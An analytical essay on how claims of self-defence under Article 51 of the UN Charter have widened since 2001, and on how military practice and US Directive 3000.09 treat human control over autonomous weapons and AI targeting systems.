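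Both methods skew the count. The first keeps a state on the list even if it changes its mind, so its count of supporters can only grow. The second relies heavily on a group declaration that does not mention the formula, even though three members of the movement had backed or joined the strikes on Islamic State as self-defence. But the choice of method makes little difference to the legal result, because custom requires widespread practice. The Lieber Institute's *Enduringly Unwilling and Unable* still gives a figure of about thirteen supporters, and even that is a small minority of the UN's 193 members.

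Some of the apparent support is also circular. In January 2017, the British Attorney General said that a number of states had confirmed the test, and cited a survey by Chachko and Deeks that counts Britain as one of them. A 2016 US government document cited three letters as state practice but attributed one of them, sent by Canada, to France. Opinio Juris' *Do Attacks on ISIS in Syria Justify the "Unwilling or Unable" Test?* (2014) recalls that Deeks, who had done much to promote the test, had admitted finding no cases in which states clearly followed it out of a sense of legal obligation.

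### Longer readings of "imminent"

Webster's formula is easier to apply to an army massing at the border than to a small group that plans in secret and may strike anywhere. In 2012, Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a set of principles for self-defence against such groups. To decide whether an attack was imminent, he would consider how likely and severe it was, whether it was part of a continuing pattern, and whether the victim was likely to get another chance to prevent it. Under his principles, a state might not need to know where the attack would happen or what form it would take.

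Under this reading, imminence depends on whether the defender will have another chance to stop the attack, rather than on how soon the attack will come. An attack six months away could count as imminent if the people planning it are about to disappear into a city. This makes sense if the defender has only one chance, but usually only the defender holds the intelligence that would show whether that is true. Bethlehem presented his principles as a proposal, not as settled law. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton, Just Security, 2026) names Israel, Britain and Australia as states that have adopted the "last window of opportunity" reading. The Non-Aligned Movement's declaration opposes any such reinterpretation in general terms, and most other governments have not endorsed this reading.

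Targeted killing by drone combines several of these claims. Targeted killing is the deliberate killing of a chosen person who is not in the attacking state's custody. Bode recounts that before 2001 most states, including the United States, publicly condemned it. The US government later defended it as self-defence against people planning attacks from countries that would not or could not stop them. In September 2015, Britain also reported a drone strike on Islamic State members in Syria to the Council as an act of individual self-defence.

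Killing terrorist suspects in this way has become more acceptable, especially since the United States killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011 and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, responded that justice had been done. But Bode found that only about seven states regularly carry out such killings (she gives that figure but names eight), and that the United States and Israel account for most of them. Some scholars read the silence of many other governments as acquiescence, while Olivier Corten and others deny that silence can prove a change in the law. Bode thinks the silence only adds to the uncertainty.

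She also saw a limit, since the controversy over the US killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020 suggested that states did not accept the killing of one another's senior officials. Just Security records that the US and Israeli strikes of 28 February 2026 killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and several other leaders. The attackers went past that limit, but this doesn't mean that other states had abandoned it.

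### The restrictive reply

Some lawyers, including Corten and Jörg Kammerhofer, hold that the core of the right has changed little. Corten denies that "unwilling or unable" has become customary law, and Kammerhofer wrote a 2015 chapter on the resilience of the restrictive rules. Their position is compatible with the law having been unclear in 2001, and Bode, who cites Kammerhofer on this period, accepts that it was already in dispute. If so, some of the later "expansion" consists of old disagreements that governments now air more openly.

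Brunnée and Toope explain why the wider claims have had trouble winning support. They hold that a legal rule must be general, clear and consistent with the rest of the law. States have applied the "unwilling or unable" formula only to countries in the Global South, and a weak government may have to choose between consenting to foreign operations and having them happen without its consent. The formula also has no agreed test of ability. The Western coalition judged Syria unwilling or unable to act even though Syria was fighting Islamic State with Russian help. If the exception grows wide enough, it will defeat the ban on the use of force.

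The legal scholar Noam Lubell disputes that the formula widens the right of self-defence. Force must be a last resort, so if the local government is willing and able to stop the attacks, the victim has no need to use it. On his account, the test is an additional restraint on a state that already has a right to defend itself. Brunnée and Toope agree that the question belongs under necessity, but they object that governments use it to avoid first asking whether the target country bears any responsibility for the attack. The test restrains states in the way Lubell describes only if that earlier question has been answered.

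### Why so many wars are called self-defence

Hurd's 2016 article offers an explanation for why governments keep trying to widen this one exception. Before the Charter, they could go to war openly over territory or trade. The Charter took away those reasons and left a single ground on which a state may decide for itself to fight. A government that wants to use force for any other purpose now has a strong incentive to describe it as self-defence. According to Hurd, the ban is therefore permissive as well as restrictive, because the law encourages "states to go to war under the banner of self-defence" and gives them respectable language for doing so.

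Bode accepts much of this, and notes that states have rarely justified force on grounds other than self-defence. The exceptions show that states can resist the pressure to invoke it. The United States avoided claiming self-defence over Cuba in 1962 and relied on Security Council resolutions over Iraq in 2003. NATO's defenders described its 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia as illegal but legitimate, because it aimed to prevent atrocities. In January 2026, US forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff used the language of law enforcement, calling the operation "an apprehension mission" (WTOP, *Maduro's arrest, a sovereign line crossed*, 2026).

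Hurd's mechanism also leaves open whether a description succeeds. A government can easily call a raid defensive, but the claim changes the meaning of Article 51 only if others come to accept it. The events of 2025 and 2026 tested how many would accept such claims.

### Drug boats and Iran

In September 2025, the United States began attacking boats that it said were carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the eastern Pacific. An early count by Tyler (2026) found 20 strikes and 80 deaths, and the campaign has continued since. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, said the country was exercising "its inherent right of self-defense" under Article 51 (Latin Times). The administration treated drug trafficking itself as an armed attack on the United States.

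The US claim of self-defence against alleged drug boats goes well beyond the earlier claims about armed groups. Al-Qaeda had killed thousands of people in violent attacks, whereas a smuggler sells to willing customers. Chatham House concluded that shipping drugs is clearly not an armed attack, and that labelling a cartel a terrorist organisation does not change this. A group of UN experts also rejected the claim, according to CounterVortex's *UN experts demand end to US strikes on 'drug boats'*. After the first strike, the Atlantic Council's *Was Trump's strike on an alleged Venezuelan drug boat legal?* noted that the United States did not seem to have sent the Security Council the required report.

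The war with Iran produced a fuller legal record. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and several Council members condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter, according to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025). The United States then bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The US Mission to the United Nations (2025), in its letter of 27 June, claimed collective self-defence against the threat that Iran's nuclear programme posed to Israel. It added that the strikes had advanced "vital U.S. interests", which is not a ground for self-defence. In Armed Activities, the Court said that Article 51 does not allow force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond its terms. Iran called the American claim "legally unfounded" in a reply circulated by the United Nations (2025).

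On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale and while negotiations were under way. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Waltz wrote that any analysis of imminence must account for Iran's "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct". He cited the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979 and over 100 attacks on US forces between 2021 and 2024 by Iran's Revolutionary Guards and allied groups. The letter combined the accumulation argument with the broadest reading of imminence so far, since a government's record over 47 years cannot show when its next attack will come.

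Six weeks later, the United States changed its justification. In *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, wrote that the United States did not rely on imminence. He argued that the two countries were already in an armed conflict, so the United States did not have to assess necessity and proportionality again. He cited a 2016 speech in which a predecessor, Brian Egan, said that a state lawfully fighting an armed group need not show before every strike that another attack is imminent, and he extended this to war against a state. He also cited Bethlehem's principles, which were written for self-defence against armed groups, and argued that the last effective chance to stop a nuclear attack could come before the enemy had a nuclear weapon. In 1981, the United States had said that even the capacity to destroy another state was not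 enough to justify self-defence.

Finucane's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (Just Security, 2026) replied that Egan had spoken only of imminence, and that a US policy document from the same year as Egan's remarks required necessity and proportionality even in an ongoing conflict. President Trump had also declared the June 2025 war over. More basically, the existence of a conflict does not show that either side started it lawfully. Russia was already fighting Ukraine when it launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, and that did not make the invasion lawful. A few scholars sided with the United States. Rosa Freedman, a law professor at the University of Reading, told DW that the strikes were "completely lawful" if one considered the purpose of the law and Iran's nuclear ambitions.

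Governments were less clearly divided than the lawyers. The United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East* summarises the Council meeting on the day of the attack, where Pakistan condemned the strikes, China and Russia criticised them, and Colombia warned against "selective interpretations" of self-defence. Britain, France and Germany said they had not taken part, and avoided the legal question. Canada and Australia supported the United States in acting to keep Iran from a nuclear weapon, but the statements Hamilton quotes in Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) do not mention Article 51. Governments can support an ally politically in this way without adopting its reading of the Charter.

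On 11 March, the Council voted 13 to none, with China and Russia abstaining, to demand that Iran stop attacking its Gulf neighbours and Jordan (AFP, 2026). The resolution affirmed the right of self-defence against Iran's attacks. It had 135 sponsors and did not mention the American and Israeli strikes, according to Middle East Eye's *UN Security Council condemns Iran attacks on Gulf* (2026). The sponsors agreed that Iran could not bomb third countries, but they could still think that the first strikes were illegal too.

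Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen suggested that such mild reactions might point to a new right of "self-preservation" for states that face a threat to their existence, though they found the prospect highly problematic. Dannenbaum and Hamilton replied that neither attacker had proposed a rule it would let others use. Whether a state would let others use its rule is a good test of whether it is trying to change the law. A right to attack any country with a long record of hostility and dangerous weapons would also let Iran attack Israel, and neither the United States nor Israel has proposed such a right.

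### What changed

The law has expanded in one important respect. Many more states than before 2001 accept that an armed group can commit an armed attack, and they read this into Article 51 although its text has not changed. This is interpretive drift, but for attacks on the scale of 11 September it is hard to say that it hollows out the article, which is meant to let victims defend themselves. Fewer states accept the "unwilling or unable" formula, and fewer still accept preventive war against a state or self-defence against drug smugglers. The better view is that states acting on those last two claims breach the Charter.

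The arguments for self-defence have expanded much further than the law. Each new justification has relied on an earlier one that was narrower or still in dispute. Rubinstein, for example, used principles proposed for dealing with terrorist cells to defend a war on a country of some 90 million people. These justifications do not bind other states, but they give the next government more precedents to cite.

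It is harder to establish whether states now also face fewer consequences for making such arguments. The Council's silence about the American strikes is weak evidence, because the United States could have vetoed any criticism. Its allies' choices are more informative. Spain and, at first, Britain restricted military cooperation over the legality of the war, so the United States still faced some consequences for relying on the claim. But Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Australia had all voted that same week for a General Assembly resolution supporting Ukraine against Russia's invasion, and none of them was willing to say that the United States had broken the same rule.

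## What has military practice made of meaningful human control?

Article 51 letters give lawyers a dated record of how governments justify force, but no similar record exists for human control of weapons. No treaty obliges an army to report how long its operators take to approve a target, or what they know at the time, so researchers rely on sales brochures, accident inquiries and interviews. This evidence is best for older weapons that failed in public and weakest for the software that armies use now.

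### What the authors of the phrase wanted

In 2013, Article 36 asked for an informed operator, a positive action by a person, and accountability for the outcome. Three years later its managing partner, Richard Moyes, worked out a fuller version with the political scientist Heather Roff. In a briefing paper for diplomats in Geneva, Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, named four elements of human control:

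- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the weapon and the place where it will operate.
- A person acts while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention remains possible.
- People are accountable for what happens.

The third element is less strict than it sounds. Roff and Moyes allowed "another system, process, or human" to intervene, and thought "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. They offered the four elements as working tools and considered where to draw the line a political question. A government could accept all four and still dispute where the line falls for any given weapon.

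In a companion paper, Article 36 explained why it wanted control over "individual attacks". The law of war requires those who plan or decide on an attack to check the target and weigh the likely harm to civilians. An attack can include several strikes on several objects, but it must have some limits in space and time, or the legal judgment becomes too general to protect anyone. Article 36 feared that autonomous weapons would stretch those limits. Suppose a commander approves a one-hour search for tanks in a single valley. A few years later, another commander approves a week-long search across a province, and army lawyers call that one attack too. Both commanders make a human judgment about an attack, but the second knows far less about what the weapon will hit.

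Other definitions were less strict. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wanted operators to make informed, conscious decisions, have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and use tested weapons they have been trained on. They based this definition on how people control existing weapons, and warned against setting a standard that ordinary weapons would fail.

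Roff and Moyes also left open how far current practice should shape what people expect in future, given that control over existing weapons is already limited. By then, armed forces had been operating automatic weapons for more than thirty years.

### A few seconds to decide

Navies began to automate their air defences in the 1970s because crews could not react fast enough to sea-skimming missiles. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems from around the world. In automatic mode, several of the short-range systems, including the Goalkeeper and the Pantsir-S1, take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it.

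Automation also changed the operator's job. Crews who once tracked and selected targets now watch the system do it and step in if something looks wrong. Bode and Watts describe this as a move from active control to passive supervision, and argue that the new role is smaller and harder. Operators may have nothing to do for hours, then have a few seconds to find the mistake in a calculation they did not make and cannot see.

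The catalogue has limits, which its compilers acknowledge. It relies on public sources, and manufacturers may overstate or understate what their products do. The rules of engagement, which set when crews may fire and in which mode, are mostly secret and change with the situation. The six-second figure therefore describes what the machine can do, and nobody outside the armed forces knows how often crews let it operate that way.

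Bode and Watts studied what operators do in practice by examining five incidents in which four of these systems shot down civilian airliners or friendly aircraft. The clearest evidence comes from the American Patriot, which shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. The Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, using criteria based on missiles found worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. The system's electronic check for friendly aircraft got no response. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training.

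In the twelve years before the invasion, the US Army had reduced the experience and training of Patriot crews because it trusted the automatic mode. That trust came largely from the Patriot's reported performance in the 1991 Gulf War. According to official figures, it destroyed 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report put the true figure below 9 per cent. Unlike the hospital that rechecked its old scans and had good evidence that shorter reviews worked, the Army relied on disputed success rates and had not fixed the causes of near misses with friendly aircraft.

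Since 1987, US law has forbidden missile defence systems to use lethal fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority", but nobody defined "affirmative human decision". John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile defence system for the Army, wrote that the Army considered the requirement met even by "not much more than having a warm body" at the controls. In automatic mode, the Patriot could fire unless the operator vetoed it.

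The oldest of the five incidents is harder to blame on automation. In July 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then the Navy's newest air defence system. The captain decided to fire four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. Aegis showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew told him that it was descending, as an attacking jet might. The captain also did not know that the system had automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing elsewhere. The USS Sides, a nearby frigate without Aegis, received the same radar data, and its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter.

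On the Vincennes, people made the decision to fire, and the machine's data were correct. Bode and Watts attribute the mistake to the way a complex system presented information to a crew under stress. That is plausible, but the Navy had also loosened its rules of engagement after an Iraqi jet hit another American ship in 1987, killing 37 sailors. A captain with stricter orders might have waited, even with the same information on his screens.

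The two remaining cases provide weaker evidence about automation, because investigators never established which mode the crews were using. In 2014, a Buk launcher in eastern Ukraine destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, killing 298 people. It was probably operating without the radar and command vehicles that normally support it. In January 2020, an Iranian Tor-M1 crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176. The crew expected American cruise missiles, could not reach their superiors, and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar.

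Accident cases like these show how supervision fails, but not how often an operator notices a mistake and stops it. They also provide some evidence that practice became stricter. After the Vincennes disaster, the Navy spent seven years on research and redesigned the Aegis displays. After the Iraq shootings, Patriot crews had to get specific permission from an Air Force controller before firing. Hawley complained that this "took Patriot out of the fight", since ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a phone call. Bode and Watts mention the new Patriot rule only in a footnote, and add that crew training barely changed. Even so, the rule counts against any account in which human control only shrinks.

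### Weapons that search

A loitering munition is a small expendable aircraft that circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into the target. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 models that at least 16 states had acquired. Manufacturers advertise most of them as having a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must authorise each strike, can watch through a data link and can call the strike off. The best-known exception, the Israeli Harpy, is built to attack radars, and many experts regard it as a true autonomous weapon.

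*Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) gives figures for a selection of munitions designed for use against people. Depending on the model, they can stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours and have a range of 5 to 50 kilometres. A munition with a 50-kilometre range can reach any point in an area of nearly 8,000 square kilometres. The person who launches it may not know what it will strike, and the people below may move several times before it strikes. Article 36 argued in 2016 that, when the surroundings are equally complex, a larger area and a longer flight always mean less control.

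Human control then depends entirely on the operator's final approval, and many of these munitions seem able to attack without it. Bode calls this a latent capability and thinks warring parties that have it may eventually use it. Her evidence that it exists comes largely from manufacturers' hints, which are hard to check.

There are conflicting accounts of how much control a human has over the Turkish Kargu-2, a small rotor-driven munition. Promotional material in 2018 and 2020 described "both autonomous and manual modes", deep-learning algorithms and possibly facial recognition. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used weapons including the Kargu-2 the year before. Peace News' *It's time to stop the drift towards 'Killer Robots'* quotes the panel as saying that retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged".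 The panel classed the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon. Its manufacturer, STM, then stated that the operator fully performs the Kargu-2's missions, "in line with the Man-in-the-Loop principle".

The panel listed the Kargu-2 together with other uncrewed aircraft and did not document any specific attack it carried out without an operator. The episode therefore does not prove that a machine chose to kill someone in Libya, but it does show that the manufacturer described the same product differently to customers and to critics. A 2018 House of Lords report had already found that defence companies emphasise autonomy in their marketing and play it down when the UN takes an interest.

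### Software that proposes targets

Some of the most widely used military AI systems are decision support systems, which don't fire weapons. They search images, intercepted messages and other data and suggest targets to people, who decide whether to attack. Bode names the three cases that journalists have covered most: Israel's systems in Gaza, the American Project Maven, and several systems in Ukraine.

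The most detailed account of AI targeting in Gaza is Yuval Abraham's article "Lavender", which +972 Magazine published in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers early in the war often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and checking the target's sex would have caught few of these mistakes.

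The Israeli army replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists. It described its systems as tools that help analysts, who must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and outsiders have not seen the records that would confirm their figures, though several people with direct experience gave him similar accounts. Both the army and the officers could be telling the truth, because the army described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. In that case, the officers were either breaking the rules or no longer thought the rules required more than 20 seconds.

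American officials have been more open about Project Maven, which uses AI to find objects in images and other sensor data. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that Maven had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on one day that February. One operator estimated that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. US Central Command said that a person checks the result at every step that involves AI. Manson had access to named officials and working soldiers, so her account is easier to verify than Abraham's, but the hourly figures come from one operator's estimate of his own speed.

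Short reviews do not prove that control has failed. A person might check a well-presented target in 45 seconds as thoroughly as a badly presented one in two minutes, just as the hospital's doctors caught as many errors with the suspicious area marked. Testing this would require comparing how many wrong targets get past reviewers with and without the software, and neither army has published those figures. But psychologists have documented automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment. Bode adds that people under pressure tend to prefer acting to waiting.

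This software also makes it harder to say who is in control. Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* records that General Sir Richard Barrons, who helped write the country's defence review, told a parliamentary committee he regretted the word "targeting" because the web is really "the architecture of command and control now". In such a network, one analyst may confirm an identity, another estimate the civilian harm and a third approve the strike, all using information that software has selected.

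### The words in Geneva

While armies were developing autonomous weapons, diplomats were discussing what to call the human role in using them. The parties to the CCW held their first expert meeting on these weapons in May 2014, and Article 36 gave delegates briefing papers on its phrase "meaningful human control", according to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The Australian Army Research Centre records a meeting at which Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly backed human control over individual attacks. By April 2016, Kathleen Lawand of the International Committee of the Red Cross saw broad agreement among states that humans must keep control over weapons and the use of force, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons systems*.

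The states agreed on the word "control" but not on how much control they meant or over what. The United States preferred "human judgment", the term in its own directive. The eleven guiding principles that the CCW's parties endorsed in 2019 refer to "human-machine interaction" rather than "meaningful human control". This interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that the weapon's use complies with the law. "Interaction" is a much weaker word than "control", since a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is interacting with a machine.

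Texts from outside the Geneva talks gave humans a role further from the use of the weapon. In 2013, the NGO Article 36 had written about the person who starts the attack. The call to action from the 2023 summit in The Hague calls for "human oversight of the use of AI systems". The US-sponsored Political Declaration of the same year says senior officials should "effectively and appropriately oversee" the development and deployment of military AI, but a minister could meet that standard by reading quarterly reports.

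Negotiators in Geneva later used the formula "context-appropriate" human judgment and control in their working draft, known as the rolling text. The formula combines "judgment", the term the Americans wanted, with "control", the term most other delegations wanted. In 2016, Article 36 had argued that every available adjective was equally vague until states spelled out what it required. But it had preferred "meaningful" because it was general, whereas "appropriate" depended on the context. Under the newer formula, a government that wants less control can say that the context calls for less. But the formula also allows states to demand more control in a city than at sea, which a single fixed level would not.

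States were negotiating a first text, and "meaningful human control" was the campaigners' opening proposal. States had never adopted the phrase as a commitment, so changing it did not revise one. Nor was this interpretive drift, because the words themselves changed.

A government can also make a promise of human control easier to keep by redefining autonomy. Britain has said that it does not possess fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. Its Ministry of Defence, in doctrine published in 2011 and 2017, defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". No existing weapon can do this, so Britain could acquire a munition that finds and attacks targets by itself without breaking that promise. The House of Lords committee found in 2018 that the definition hampered Britain's participation in the international debate, and asked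 the government to align it with other countries' definitions.

On 21 November 2026, the CCW's parties agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after thirteen years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat that month, experts have two years to draft a text, and governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The parties decide by consensus, so either country can block any wording, including a definition of control that its own weapons would not meet.

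### Critics of the concept

Some critics think better wording would not help, because the concept directs attention to the wrong place. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Merel Ekelhof objected that people in the debate tend to picture one operator and one weapon, whereas armed forces distribute control across a long targeting process. A pilot who drops a guided bomb on coordinates that other people have checked may know very little about the target, yet few would call that bomb an autonomous weapon. In her view, the question should be whether the whole organisation has control.

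Bode and Watts accept that control depends on design and the conditions of use as well as on the operator. But they give most weight to the moment of use, when they want the operator to understand how the system selects targets, know the situation and be able to question what the machine proposes. The Patriot shootings support this emphasis. The British inquiry listed faults in the software, training and procedures, and a capable operator was the last person who could have made up for all of them. But Ekelhof's point explains why armies can sincerely claim to be in control when their operators have only seconds, since the armies are also counting the months of planning that came before.

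Elke Schwarz argued in *The (Im)possibility of Meaningful Human Control for Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018) that people who work inside fast digital systems adapt to the system's logic, so their judgment is no longer independent. If she is right, operators cannot exercise meaningful control of such weapons even when a rule requires it, and states would do better to ban some weapons outright, as the Red Cross has proposed. The 2003 shootings fit her account, but the captain of the Sides judged correctly with the same data and the same few minutes as the captain of the Vincennes.

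### Has a reduced role become the norm?

Bode concludes that the current norm "appears to accept a reduced form of human control" as appropriate. She thinks this norm emerged unintentionally, as states designed and used such systems step by step over decades.

States have never agreed on what "meaningful human control" requires, so military practice cannot have eroded a shared meaning of it. The NGO Article 36 coined the phrase in 2013, long after the first automatic naval guns entered service. The phrase itself provides no baseline for judging whether practice has reduced human control.

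Other baselines are available, but each helps with only some questions. One is the practice of earlier crews, and between 1991 and 2003 the Army did come to ask less of its Patriot operators. Another is a government's own earlier statements, such as Britain's promise. A third is the law. Bode notes that no provision of the law of war says that weapons must stay under human control, but she cites the lawyer Christof Heyns, who argued that the law had always assumed it. Until recently only people could decide to use force, so nobody had needed to write it down. This assumption is the strongest baseline for criticising a weapon with no human involvement, but it is less useful for judging whether six seconds of involvement is enough.

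It is also unclear whether tolerated practice amounts to a norm. The best evidence that it does comes from Geneva, where Bode observed the talks from 2017 to 2021. She reports that when delegations mention existing air defences at all, some present them as a gold standard of human control. Those delegations are defending the practice in public, not just staying silent about it. But these weapons mostly shoot at missiles, and a navy can accept six seconds of supervision to save a ship without accepting it for attacks on people.

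Public statements about attacks on people lean the other way. STM insisted that an operator performs the Kargu-2's missions, and the Israeli army insisted that analysts examine every target. If a reduced human role had become acceptable, neither would have had much reason to deny having reduced it. By the reasoning of the Nicaragua judgment, such denials confirm the rule. But what they confirm is fairly limited, because both organisations affirmed that a person decides and neither said how much time or information that person must have.

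The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Bode's. Many states accept brief human supervision of machines that defend against missiles. When the target is a person, they publicly agree that a human must make the decision, but they have not agreed on what makes that decision more than a formality. Armies are answering that question with their own routines. Because most of these routines are secret, other governments' silence about them does not count as acquiescence.

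Bode first recommends that states specify what the human is there to do, which would make the gap easier to close. She recommends this because the debate has mentioned several purposes: to catch the system's errors, to stop it in an emergency, to slow decisions down, to bear responsibility, or to protect the dignity of the person under attack. An officer who spends 20 seconds reviewing a name can bear responsibility for the strike but is unlikely to discover that the system has identified the wrong person.

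## What does "appropriate levels of human judgment" require of the US military?

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012, and the Department kept those words when it reissued the directive in January 2023. Anyone asking whether American practice has drifted can therefore start from a fixed text. The Geneva talks provide no such text, and states never adopted "meaningful human control" as a commitment.

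### Which weapons the directive covers

The Department of Defense sorts weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it; the directive's term for this is "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only what an operator has selected, either a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of target, such as every tank of a certain model, does not count as a group.

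Semi-autonomous weapons may find and track possible targets, suggest them to the operator and time the shot, provided that the operator decides which ones to attack. A weapon's category also depends on how the military intends to use it, even if it is capable of more. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. The Altius therefore reportedly works as a semi-autonomous weapon, but it could become an autonomous one if the military decided to use it differently.

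The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or unarmed vehicles. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it is unclear whether it covers software that proposes targets to a headquarters, as Project Maven does. The directive mentions suggesting targets only as something a weapon system may do. Human Rights Watch pointed out in its review of the 2023 version that the directive also does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

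### Rules for procedure, standards for substance

The directive generally sets precise rules for who must approve a weapon and when, but much vaguer standards for what approvers should accept.

| Provision | What it requires | Rule or standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | A design that allows commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels" of it | Standard |
| Use | "Appropriate care", and compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement | Standard, plus rules from elsewhere |
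| Time and area | The weapon keeps to limits that match the commander's intentions; otherwise it stops or asks an operator | Rule, but the commander sets the limits |
| Testing | Realistic tests that give "sufficient confidence" in the weapon | Standard |
| Senior review | Three named officials approve the weapon before formal development, and three before fielding | Rule on who and when; standards on what they check |
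| Modified weapons | A new review if the changes "substantially differ" from what officials approved | Standard |
| Exemptions | Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review | Mostly rules |
| Waiver | The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for "urgent military need" | Rule on who; standard on when |

The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both stages of the senior review. The Department's research chief joins them for the first stage and its acquisition chief for the second. In the first stage, before development, they check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. In the second, before fielding, they check that the operators' training and procedures also allow that judgment.

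Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. Operator-supervised weapons that fire at equipment and not at people are also exempt if they defend uncrewed vehicles, or if they defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks. Exempt weapons must still meet the design and testing requirements. Similarly, the waiver lifts the senior review but not the requirement to allow for human judgment.

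That requirement obliges engineers to design weapons that *allow* commanders and operators to exercise judgment, and the services must train operators to exercise it. But the directive doesn't require an operator to spend a certain amount of time on a target or to know a certain amount about it.

### How officials read "appropriate"

US officials have openly declined to settle what "appropriate" means. According to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the term was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on where a weapon operates. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by two outside researchers, says that in the US view the level varies with the weapon, the setting and the mission, and can differ between functions of the same weapon. A system that shoots down drones during an attack may need less human input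 than a loitering munition over a city.

On this reading, a commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to launch the weapon and what it may attack. A person does not have to decide on each target. The directive could hardly require that, since it contains a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets.

In March 2026, the US delegation in Geneva rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. This wording is arguably weaker than the directive's, because an operator who honestly tries to assess a target in six seconds is acting in good faith. Under the directive's "appropriate levels", someone can at least ask whether six seconds is enough.

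Even so, the directive rules out some weapons. Article 36's operator, who presses a button whenever a light comes on, would probably fail, because the directive requires displays that help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions". A weapon that its crew could not switch off, or one that kept searching for targets past its time limit, would also fail. But most armies would want to avoid these faults anyway. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote a definition of meaningful human control in 2015 and ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office by 2023, said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

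Outsiders can't check whether reviewers have ever found a weapon's level of human judgment too low. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told the news site Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. In January 2023, an official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons. The 2019 answer does not show that the Department was evading its own rule, because most American weapons were semi-autonomous or defensive, and the directive does not cover early research, where the most advanced autonomous projects still were. Still, for at least six years the review produced no decisions that could clarify what "appropriate" meant.

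### What changed in 2023

The reissued directive grew from 15 pages to 24, but Horowitz described the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". He attributed the timing to a rule requiring the Department to update, reissue or cancel its directives every ten years. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* also cited changes in the Department and the world.

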